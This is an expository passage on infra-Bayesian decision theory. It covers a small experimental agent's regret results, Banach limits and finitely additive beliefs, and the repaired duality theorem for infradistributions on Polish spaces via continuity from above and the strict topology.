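In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. It handles decision problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The program stores an infradistribution as a finite list of a-measures, the minimal points that are not mixtures of other minimal points. The update before normalisation is linear, so it creates no new extreme points, and the program can update each stored a-measure separately.

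The implementation needs none of the topology. On a finite set every function is continuous, some pair in a finite list always gives the smallest value, and the program compares only finitely many policies. But a finite set of outcomes does not guarantee a finite list. The penalty c(p) = (p − ½)² on a space with two points corresponds to the pairs ((p, 1 − p), (p − ½)²) for all p between 0 and 1. Each is the only worst case for some bet, so no finite list represents this belief exactly. Lists can also grow quickly when an agent combines hypotheses. A weighted mixture has one a-measure for each way of choosing one from every hypothesis, so mixing ten hypotheses with two a-measures each can require up to 1,024.

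With a single a-measure, the agent made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four test problems. In another test, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms that pay 1 or 0. The probability of paying 1 could change at every step, but stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

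A third test shows what caution can gain and cost. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also carried a small chance of losing 1000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better but used the worst case for whether the world was risky. The median total regret, measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, was:

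| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian agent's prior for a risky world | Bayesian agent (greedy) | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent had a large advantage when the Bayesian prior was badly wrong. When the prior was right, the agent had no advantage if most worlds were risky and a clear disadvantage if most were safe.

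Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second, open box. The closed box held 10 or nothing, and the open box held 1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box yields 10α on average, and taking both yields 10(1 − α) + 1. Taking only the closed box is better when α > 0.55, and the agent switched choices at this accuracy. The agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so an agent that ranked policies by ordinary expected value would have made the same choice.

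The program handles only small collections of hypotheses and non-negative measures, and its regret can grow in proportion to time. Extending it to continuous state spaces and decisions over many steps remains an open problem. An exact treatment of infinite histories would again require limits of beliefs and policies, which the program avoids by using finite lists.

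## Spaces that are not compact: a broken duality and its repair

The Riesz–Markov theorem and the duality theorem for infradistributions both assume that X is compact. Many outcome spaces are not compact, such as the real line or the set ℕ = {1, 2, 3, …} of possible times of an event. Continuous functions on such a space can be unbounded, so one usually works with C_b(X), the bounded continuous functions, where ‖f‖ is now the supremum of |f(x)|. Some positive, normalised linear functionals on C_b(X) do not come from any measure on X. A nonlinear version of this problem arose when Appel extended infra-Bayesianism to such spaces.

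### Banach limits

Let any two natural numbers be at distance 1. Every function on ℕ is then continuous, and C_b(ℕ) is the set of bounded sequences. Consider the averages

A_n(f) = (f(1) + … + f(n))/n,

which are expectations under the uniform distributions on {1, …, n}. Each A_n is a list of numbers, one in [−‖f‖, ‖f‖] for each f. By Tychonoff's theorem the product of these intervals is compact, so the A_n have a cluster point L: for any finitely many sequences f and any ε > 0, infinitely many n have A_n(f) within ε of L(f) for all of these f at once. As in the compactness proof for P(X), L is again linear, positive and normalised.

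Let Sf be the shifted sequence f(2), f(3), …. Then A_n(Sf) − A_n(f) = (f(n + 1) − f(1))/n, which tends to 0, so L(Sf) = L(f). A positive, normalised linear functional with this property is a Banach limit. It gives every convergent sequence its limit, because repeated shifts bring the sequence uniformly close to that limit. It gives the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … the value ½, because this sequence and its shift have the same value and sum to the constant sequence 1.

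For other sequences the value depends on the choice of L. Let f(n) be 1 if the first digit of n is 1, and 0 otherwise. Then A_n(f) is 1/9 for n = 9, 99, 999 and so on, but about 0.579, 0.558 and 0.556 for n = 19, 199 and 1999, and it approaches 5/9 as this second sequence continues. A cluster point of the averages along the first sequence of n therefore gives f the value 1/9, while one along the second gives it 5/9.

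No countably additive measure μ on ℕ represents a Banach limit L. The indicator of {k} is a sequence that converges to 0, so μ would give each number probability 0 and hence give ℕ probability 0, although L(1) = 1. L also fails Daniell's condition, because the indicators of {n + 1, n + 2, …} decrease to 0 at every point as n grows, but L gives each of them the value 1.

### The added points

The Stone–Čech compactification βX is a compact Hausdorff space that contains X as a dense subset and to which every f in C_b(X) extends continuously. We construct βℕ by identifying each number n with the list of values f(n), one for each f in C_b(ℕ), and taking the closure of the set of these lists in the product of intervals above. The extension of f sends each point of βℕ to its entry for f.

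C_b(ℕ) and C(βℕ) therefore contain the same functions, and by Kakutani's theorem every positive, normalised linear functional on C_b(ℕ) comes from exactly one regular probability measure on βℕ. More generally, *Adjoint bi-continuous semigroups and semigroups on the space of measures* (2008) identifies the norm dual of C_b(X) with the measures on βX.

The measure on βℕ that represents a Banach limit gives each natural number probability 0. It is countably additive, so it also gives ℕ probability 0, and all the probability lies on the points added to ℕ, which are not possible outcomes. Someone with this belief is certain that the outcome is a natural number and, for each number k, certain that it is larger than k.

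The positive, normalised linear functionals on C_b(ℕ) still form a compact set, but P(ℕ) is not closed in it. For example, no cluster point of the sequence of uniform beliefs on {1, …, n} is in P(ℕ).

### Finitely additive beliefs

De Finetti accepted beliefs of this kind. The standard example is a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, which countable additivity rules out because equal probabilities add up to either 0 or infinity. A Banach limit gives each number probability 0 and the even numbers probability ½. If these probabilities are used as betting prices, no finite combination of bets leads to a sure loss, so they are coherent in de Finetti's sense. On this view, countable additivity is a mathematical convenience that should not restrict which opinions a person may hold.

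One objection is that infinitely many bets do lead to a sure loss. For each k, the person would give away a bet that pays 1 if the number is k. Someone who takes all these bets receives 1 for certain. De Finetti can reply that nobody can make infinitely many trades.

Another objection arises when two people each draw a number from the fair lottery and the larger number wins a prize. Before looking at their ticket, the first person considers the two tickets equally good and would pay nothing to swap. After looking, whatever number they see, they are certain that the other number is larger, so they would pay almost the full value of the prize to swap. They know in advance that looking will make them want to swap. Bayes' rule also gives no posterior after any observation that puts an upper bound on the number, because every such observation has probability 0.

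### A gap in the infra-Bayesian duality

Appel and Kosoy extended infradistributions to Polish spaces. A Polish space has a countable dense subset, and its topology comes from a complete metric. Compact metric spaces, ℕ and the real line are examples. One reason to want this generality is that updating on a continuous likelihood function restricts X to the set where the likelihood is positive, and this set need not be compact even if X is.

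They also let h value every function in C_b(X), not only those between 0 and 1. In the corrected theory, h must be monotone and concave, with h(0) ≥ 0, and it must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning |h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ‖f − g‖. I will call h *representable* if

h(f) = the infimum of m(f) + b over some set of a-measures (m, b).

Appel later found that the proof of the extended duality was wrong. The proof relied on M(X) being the dual of C_b(X), which is true in the sup norm when X is compact but false for ℕ. His counterexample is the functional h(f) = lim inf f(n) on C_b(ℕ), which is monotone, concave and 1-Lipschitz, with h(0) = 0.

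Suppose a set of a-measures represented h. Since h(0) = 0, the set would contain a pair (m, b) with b < 0.1. Let f_n be 0 up to n and 1 afterwards. Then m(f_n) is the m-mass of {n + 1, n + 2, …}, which tends to 0 by countable additivity. So m(f_n) + b would be below 0.2 for large n, but h(f_n) = 1 for every n.

On βℕ, lim inf f is the smallest value that the extended f takes on the added points. The credal set of this functional consists of all probability measures on those points, and none of them is a belief about ℕ.

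The original theorem also had a condition about compact sets, which lim inf violates. The counterexample therefore refutes the proof, whose crucial step was supposed to follow from continuity and concavity alone, but it doesn't settle whether the theorem as stated was true.

### Continuity from above

A functional h is continuous from above if h(f_n) → h(f) whenever functions f_n in C_b(X) decrease pointwise to a function f in C_b(X). The repaired duality is:

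> Let X be a Polish space, and let h be a monotone, concave, 1-Lipschitz functional on C_b(X) with h(0) ≥ 0. Then h is representable if and only if it is continuous from above.

To prove one direction, suppose h is representable, and choose a pair with m(f) + b < h(f) + ε. The functions f_n lie between f and f_1, so m(f_n) → m(f) by the dominated convergence theorem. Hence h(f_n) < h(f) + 2ε for large n, and h(f_n) ≥ h(f) by monotonicity.

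When X is compact, f_n − f decreases to 0 uniformly by Dini's theorem, so h(f_n) → h(f) for every 1-Lipschitz h. The extra condition is therefore automatic, which is why the duality on compact spaces holds without it.

Appel calls the condition "Antiscott-continuity" and states it for downward-directed families, in which any two functions have a third below both. The infimum must be taken pointwise. If it were the greatest continuous lower bound instead, even a point mass would fail the condition. On [0,1], the shrinking tents at ½ have 0 as their greatest continuous lower bound, but δ_½ gives each tent the value 1.

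When infima are taken pointwise, sequences are enough. Let f be the infimum of a directed family D. For each k, the open sets {g < f + 1/k} with g in D cover X, and if X is Polish, countably many of them already cover it. Over all k, this selects countably many members of D. Since D is directed, it contains a decreasing sequence whose n-th term is below the first n of these members, and this sequence converges to f.

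### From continuity to measures

Appel offered the proofs, which run to 115 pages, only on request. But the representation theorem has published proofs, because financial mathematicians had been working on the same question. Delbaen (2022), in *Monetary Utility Functions on C_b(X) Spaces*, recalls that Xinpeng Li asked him about it in 2014 and that it then lay on his desk as a "cold case".

Delbaen's argument is easiest to follow when h is also positively homogeneous and satisfies h(f + r) = h(f) + r for constants r. The Polish space X is a dense subset of some compact metric space K, and K∖X is a union of countably many compact sets F_1, F_2, …. (If X = ℕ, K can be ℕ with a single point ∞ added.) On the functions that extend continuously to K, h is the lower expectation of a credal set 𝒮 of beliefs on K. Some of these beliefs may give K∖X positive probability, but Delbaen shows that those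 giving it probability zero are dense in 𝒮.

Fix one of the sets F_j and a number ε between 0 and 1. Let V be the set of μ in 𝒮 with μ(F_j) < ε. It is open in 𝒮, because the probability of a closed event cannot drop in a weak-* limit. Suppose V is not dense. Its closure W is convex, so there are a continuous f on K with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 and a belief μ_0 in 𝒮 such that

μ_0(f) < 0 ≤ μ(f) for every μ in W.

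(If V is empty, take f = −1.) Let φ(x) = max(1 − d(x, F_j), 0), which is 1 on F_j and less than 1 elsewhere, and let

g_n = f + φ^n/ε.

Every μ in W satisfies μ(g_n) ≥ μ(f) ≥ 0. Every other μ in 𝒮 has μ(F_j) ≥ ε, so μ(g_n) ≥ −1 + μ(F_j)/ε ≥ 0. Hence h(g_n) ≥ 0 for every n. On X, where φ < 1, the functions g_n decrease to f, so h(f) ≥ 0 by continuity from above. But h(f) ≤ μ_0(f) < 0, a contradiction.

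So V is open and dense for every F_j and every ε = 1/N. By the Baire category theorem, countably many dense open subsets of a compact space have a dense intersection. The intersection of these sets V is the set 𝒮_0 of beliefs in 𝒮 that assign probability 0 to K∖X. Since 𝒮_0 is dense, h(f) is the infimum of μ(f) over 𝒮_0 for every f that extends to K.

Any other f in C_b(X) is a decreasing limit of such functions, namely

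f_n(x) = the supremum over y in X of f(y) − n·d(x, y).

Each f_n is Lipschitz, so it extends to K. Both h and the infimum over 𝒮_0 are continuous from above, so they also agree at f.

Delbaen treats penalties by applying the same argument to pairs of a measure and a number, but keeps the condition h(f + r) = h(f) + r, which infradistributions can violate. A theorem in *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on C_b* (Nendel, 2022) does not need that condition. Nendel states it for convex functionals, with continuity from below instead of from above. After a change of sign, it implies that a monotone, concave functional on C_b(X) is continuous from above exactly when it is an infimum of m(f) + b over non-negative measures m and numbers b.

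This includes Appel's version. Every pair satisfies b = m(0) + b ≥ h(0) ≥ 0. Applying the pair to the constant function −t gives b − t·m(X) ≥ h(−t) ≥ h(0) − t for every t > 0, so m has total mass at most 1.

The restriction to continuous functions matters here. Nendel cites an example of a lower expectation h on all bounded Borel functions that is continuous from above, yet no countably additive measure μ satisfies μ(f) ≥ h(f) for every f. Appel and Kosoy considered admitting discontinuous functions but decided against it because they would then have to admit finitely additive measures.

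### The strict topology

Another way to describe the repair is to change the topology on C_b(X) so that its dual becomes M(X). A function ψ vanishes at infinity if, for every ε > 0, |ψ| < ε outside some compact set. The strict topology, as *Signature moments to characterize laws of stochastic processes* (2018) defines it, is the one generated by the seminorms

p_ψ(f) = sup |f(x)ψ(x)|,

one for each bounded ψ that vanishes at infinity. *A generator approach to stochastic monotonicity and propagation of order* (2018) credits R. C. Buck with introducing it in 1958, for locally compact spaces. On a compact space it is the norm topology, because ψ = 1 is then allowed.

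A sequence converges strictly when it is uniformly bounded and converges uniformly on every compact set. On ℕ, the functions f_n that are 0 up to n and 1 afterwards converge strictly to 0. For instance, if ψ(k) = 1/√k, then p_ψ(f_n) = 1/√(n + 1). The functions n·f_n also converge to 0 on every compact set, but p_ψ(n·f_n) = n/√(n + 1) grows without bound.

Every finite measure is strictly continuous. For a probability measure μ on a Polish space X, there are compact sets K_1 ⊂ K_2 ⊂ … with μ(X∖K_j) ≤ 4^(−j). Put K_0 = ∅, and let ψ be 2^(−j) on K_{j+1}∖K_j and 0 outside all the K_j. On K_{j+1}∖K_j, |f| is at most 2^j·p_ψ(f), and this set has probability at most 4^(−j). Summing over j ≥ 0 gives |μ(f)| ≤ 2p_ψ(f).

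Conversely, let L be a strictly continuous positive linear functional. If f_n decreases to 0 pointwise, Dini's theorem makes the convergence uniform on each compact set, and f_1 bounds the sequence. So f_n → 0 strictly, and therefore L(f_n) → 0. This is Daniell's condition, so Daniell's construction produces the measure.

Appel gives a further motivation for the strict topology. On a Polish space, let μ_n → μ mean that μ_n(f) → μ(f) for every f in C_b(X). Then f_n converges strictly to f if and only if μ_n(f_n) → μ(f) whenever beliefs μ_n → μ.

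Both parts of strict convergence are necessary. Suppose first that f_n does not converge uniformly to f on some compact set. Then, along a subsequence, the set contains points x_n at which f_n and f differ by at least some fixed ε > 0. A further subsequence converges to a point x, so the point masses δ_{x_n} converge to δ_x, but f_n(x_n) does not converge to f(x). Suppose instead that |f_n(x_n)| = c_n grows without bound. If δ_{x_n} is mixed into a fixed point mass with weight 1/√c_n, the resulting beliefs converge to the fixed point mass, but the δ_{x_n} term contributes √c_n to the size of the expectation of f_n.

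### Five equivalent conditions

Continuity from below is the mirror image of continuity from above: h(f_n) → h(f) whenever f_n increases pointwise to f. For concave h it is the stronger condition. If f_n decreases to f, then 2f − f_n increases to f, and by concavity

h(f_n) ≤ 2h(f) − h(2f − f_n),

whose right side tends to h(f). The converse is false. On ℕ, the functional inf f is the lower expectation over all of P(ℕ), so it is continuous from above. But the functions that are 1 up to n and 0 afterwards increase to the constant 1, and each has infimum 0.

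Appel's main theorem about single functionals says that the following are equivalent for a monotone, concave, 1-Lipschitz h on C_b(X) with h(0) ≥ 0:

1. For every ε > 0 and r > 0 there is a compact set C such that |h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε whenever f = g on C and both norms are at most r. (Appel calls C a compact almost-support.)
2. h is representable and continuous from below.
3. h is continuous in the strict topology.
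4. h is representable, and h(f_n) → h(f) whenever f_n → f strictly.
5. h is representable, and for every number c, the minimal points (m, b) with b ≤ c have measures in a compact set.

A minimal point here is a pair whose b is as small as its m allows. The inequality above makes "representable" redundant in condition 2.

Most of the equivalences have short proofs that use a theorem of Yuri Prokhorov. He proved that a set of non-negative measures with bounded total mass on a Polish space X has compact closure exactly when, for every δ > 0, there is a compact set C such that m(X∖C) ≤ δ for every measure m in the set.

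**2 implies 5.** Let x_1, x_2, … be dense in X, and let φ_{k,n}(x) be the smaller of 1 and k times the distance from x to {x_1, …, x_n}. For fixed k these functions decrease to 0 as n grows. So −tφ_{k,n} increases to 0 for every t > 0, and h(−tφ_{k,n}) ≥ −1 for large n. Any pair with b ≤ c then satisfies

−t·m(φ_{k,n}) + c ≥ −1, and so m(φ_{k,n}) ≤ (c + 1)/t.

We choose t and then n = n_k large enough that m(φ_{k,n_k}) ≤ δ/2^k for all these pairs at once. Let C be the set of points that lie within 1/k of {x_1, …, x_{n_k}} for every k. C is closed, and finitely many balls of any given radius cover it, so it is compact. At every point outside C, at least one φ_{k,n_k} equals 1, so m(X∖C) ≤ δ/2 + δ/4 + … = δ.

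**5 implies 1.** If ‖f‖ ≤ r, then h(f) ≤ h(0) + r, so pairs with b > h(0) + 2r + 1 do not affect the infimum. By Prokhorov's theorem, some compact C has m(X∖C) ≤ ε/(2r) for all the remaining minimal points. If f = g on C, the values that each of these points assigns to f and g differ by at most ε.

To show that **1 implies 4**, let f_n → f strictly, with all norms at most r, and let δ_n be the largest value of |f_n − f| on C. Let g_n be f_n truncated to lie between f − δ_n and f + δ_n. Then g_n = f_n on C and ‖g_n − f‖ ≤ δ_n, so |h(f_n) − h(f)| ≤ ε + δ_n. In particular, h is continuous from above and therefore representable.

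**4 implies 2**, because an increasing sequence with a limit in C_b(X) converges strictly, again by Dini's theorem.

Condition 3 needs more care because the strict topology is not metrizable when X is not compact. Appel suspected that a functional could preserve the limits of all strictly convergent sequences without being strictly continuous. Nendel proves that this cannot happen for monotone functionals, concave or not.

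The possibilities on ℕ are:

| Functional | Continuous from above | Continuous from below | Beliefs that represent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| lim inf f(n) | no | no | none on ℕ |
| inf f(n) | yes | no | all beliefs on ℕ |
| lowest expectation if the mean is at most 10 | yes | yes | a compact credal set |

In the last row, every belief gives the numbers above 2000 a total probability below 0.005. Two bets with payoffs between −1 and 1 that have the same payoffs on the numbers up to 2000 therefore have values within 0.01 of each other. In the second row, no finite set of outcomes is enough to estimate the value of a bet.

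Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi had earlier proved general representation theorems in *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures* (2015). According to Delbaen, these theorems cover the stronger kind of continuity, which includes the last row but not the second. *Convex functions on dual Orlicz spaces* (2016) gives the same division for a fixed reference measure, where continuity from above corresponds to upper semicontinuity and continuity from below corresponds to full continuity.

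If h must also give a finite value to every unbounded continuous function, no continuity assumption is needed. Delbaen proves that a lower expectation on all continuous functions comes from beliefs that share one compact support, and *Convex Increasing Functionals on C_b(X) Spaces* (Delbaen, 2022) extends this to convex functionals. Requiring finite values is very restrictive, however. It rules out a belief that gives each n probability 2^(−n), because the payoff 2^n has infinite expectation.

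Nendel's theorem also applies to Choquet integrals. For the capacity on ℕ that equals 1 on infinite sets and 0 on finite sets, the Choquet integral of f is lim sup f(n), the upper expectation conjugate to lim inf f(n). The sets {1, …, n} all have capacity 0, but their union has capacity 1. By Nendel's result, a capacity of this subadditive type comes from countably additive measures exactly when it has no such jumps along increasing sequences of open sets.

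### The connection with domain theory

The name "Antiscott" refers to Dana Scott's topology in domain theory, the study of how computations approximate their results step by step. A set is Scott-open if it contains everything above each of its members and if every increasing process whose limit lies in the set enters it before the limit. On the real line, the Scott-open sets are the half-lines (x, ∞), the empty set and the whole line. Reversing the order gives the half-lines (−∞, y), and the two families together generate the usual topology. Appel states that the strict topology on C_b(X) arises from its Scott and Antiscott topologies in the same way.

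Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, apply domain theory to credal sets on a compact metric space, where a smaller set carries more information. They describe an event by two disjoint open sets, O_1 where it certainly occurs and O_2 where it certainly does not. A compact set 𝒦 of beliefs then gives the event the interval

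[min σ(O_1), 1 − min σ(O_2)], with both minima over σ in 𝒦.

For the event "x is below ½" on [0,1], the point mass at ½ gives the interval [0, 1], because ½ belongs to neither of the open sets x < ½ and x > ½. As compact sets of beliefs shrink, their intervals shrink to the interval of the sets' intersection. The lower end converges because each set contains a belief that minimises the event's probability, a subsequence of these beliefs converges to a belief in the intersection, and the probability of an open event cannot rise in the limit.

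Edalat and colleagues also define conditional intervals. One of their examples uses four beta distributions to bound the probability of (0.4, 0.6) given evidence that certainly includes (0.3, 0.7) and certainly excludes the outer tenths of [0,1]. They report a lower bound of 0.371, but their table gives different values for Beta(2, 5) and Beta(5, 2), which are mirror images and must agree on these symmetric events. The correct lower bound is about 0.217, and the error does not affect the definition of conditional intervals.

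Their framework covers many non-compact spaces, but they construct the map from credal sets to intervals for compact X.

### Convergence of infradistributions

Let X be compact again, and let h_1, h_2, … and h be monotone, concave, 1-Lipschitz functionals on C(X) with non-negative values at 0. The natural analogue of weak-* convergence is that h_n(f) → h(f) for every f in C(X). For example, take X = [0,1] and let h_n(f) be the minimum of f on the grid 0, 1/n, …, 1. This is the lower expectation over all beliefs on the grid, and it converges to min f, the lower expectation over all beliefs on [0,1]. If f has Lipschitz constant 1, the error is at most 1/(2n).

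Appel gives several other definitions of convergence and states that they are all equivalent, on Polish spaces too. One requires that h_n(f_n) → h(f) whenever f_n → f strictly. Another requires uniform convergence on each compact set of functions. On a compact X both follow from convergence at each f, because

|h_n(f_n) − h(f)| ≤ ‖f_n − f‖ + |h_n(f) − h(f)|,

and because finitely many functions approximate a compact set of functions to any given accuracy.

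There is also a metric. The distance between h and k is

the supremum over f of |h(f) − k(f)| / max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖²),

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f. Appel first used ‖f‖ in place of its square, which gives too much weight to large functions. Let X be a single point, so that f is a number t, and let h_n(t) = min(t, n). This functional comes from two a-measures, the point mass with b = 0 and the zero measure with b = n. As n grows, h_n(t) → t for every t. But under the first metric the distance to the limit is always 1, because (t − n)/t approaches 1 for large t. With the square, the largest ratio occurs at t = 2n and is 1/(4n), or 0.025 for n = 10.

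On a compact X, convergence at each f implies convergence in this metric. The difference |h_n(f) − h(f)| is at most |h_n(0) − h(0)| + 2‖f‖, so the ratio is small when ‖f‖ is large, and also when ‖f‖ is bounded and Lip(f) is large. The remaining functions have bounded norms and Lipschitz constants, so by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem they form a compact set, on which convergence is uniform.

The functionals h of this kind with h(0) ≤ c form a compact set, by almost the same proof as for P(X). Their values h(f) lie between −‖f‖ and c + ‖f‖, and monotonicity, concavity and the Lipschitz bound are again closed conditions on finitely many values at a time. The duality theorem, used in place of the Riesz–Markov theorem, shows that each limit comes from a set of a-measures. The conditions h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 are also preserved under limits, so the normalised functionals form a compact set too.

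Without the bound on h(0), values can tend to infinity, as with the functionals n + min f. Appel therefore adds one more functional, which is infinite everywhere and corresponds to the empty set of a-measures. The Lipschitz bound is also necessary. On a one-point space, where a function is a single number t between 0 and 1, the functionals min(nt, 1) are normalised and concave, but their limit jumps from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at every t > 0.

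The last step of the compactness proof fails on ℕ. Let h_n(f) be the infimum of f(k) over k > n, which is the lower expectation of f over all beliefs that give {1, …, n} probability 0. Each h_n is representable. As n grows, h_n(f) increases to lim inf f(k), but this limit functional is not representable. The credal sets are nested and their intersection is empty, even though the functionals converge to a finite limit.

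To exclude such cases, Appel generalises Prokhorov's theorem. A set of strictly continuous functionals with bounded values at 0 is compact exactly when it is closed and, for every ε and r, all its members share one compact almost-support. Part of this is easy to check. If a shared set C satisfies condition 1 for every h_n, the inequality |h_n(f) − h_n(g)| ≤ ε also holds for any limit, so the limit is strictly continuous. Nendel proves a closely related result for families of concave, monotone functionals whose values at constants satisfy a common bound. Such a family has a shared estimate on compact sets exactly when h(−f_n) → h(0) uniformly over the family for every sequence f_n that decreases to 0. The functionals h_n on ℕ do not satisfy this condition, because if f_j is 0 up to j and 1 afterwards, then h_n(−f_j) = −1 for every n and j.
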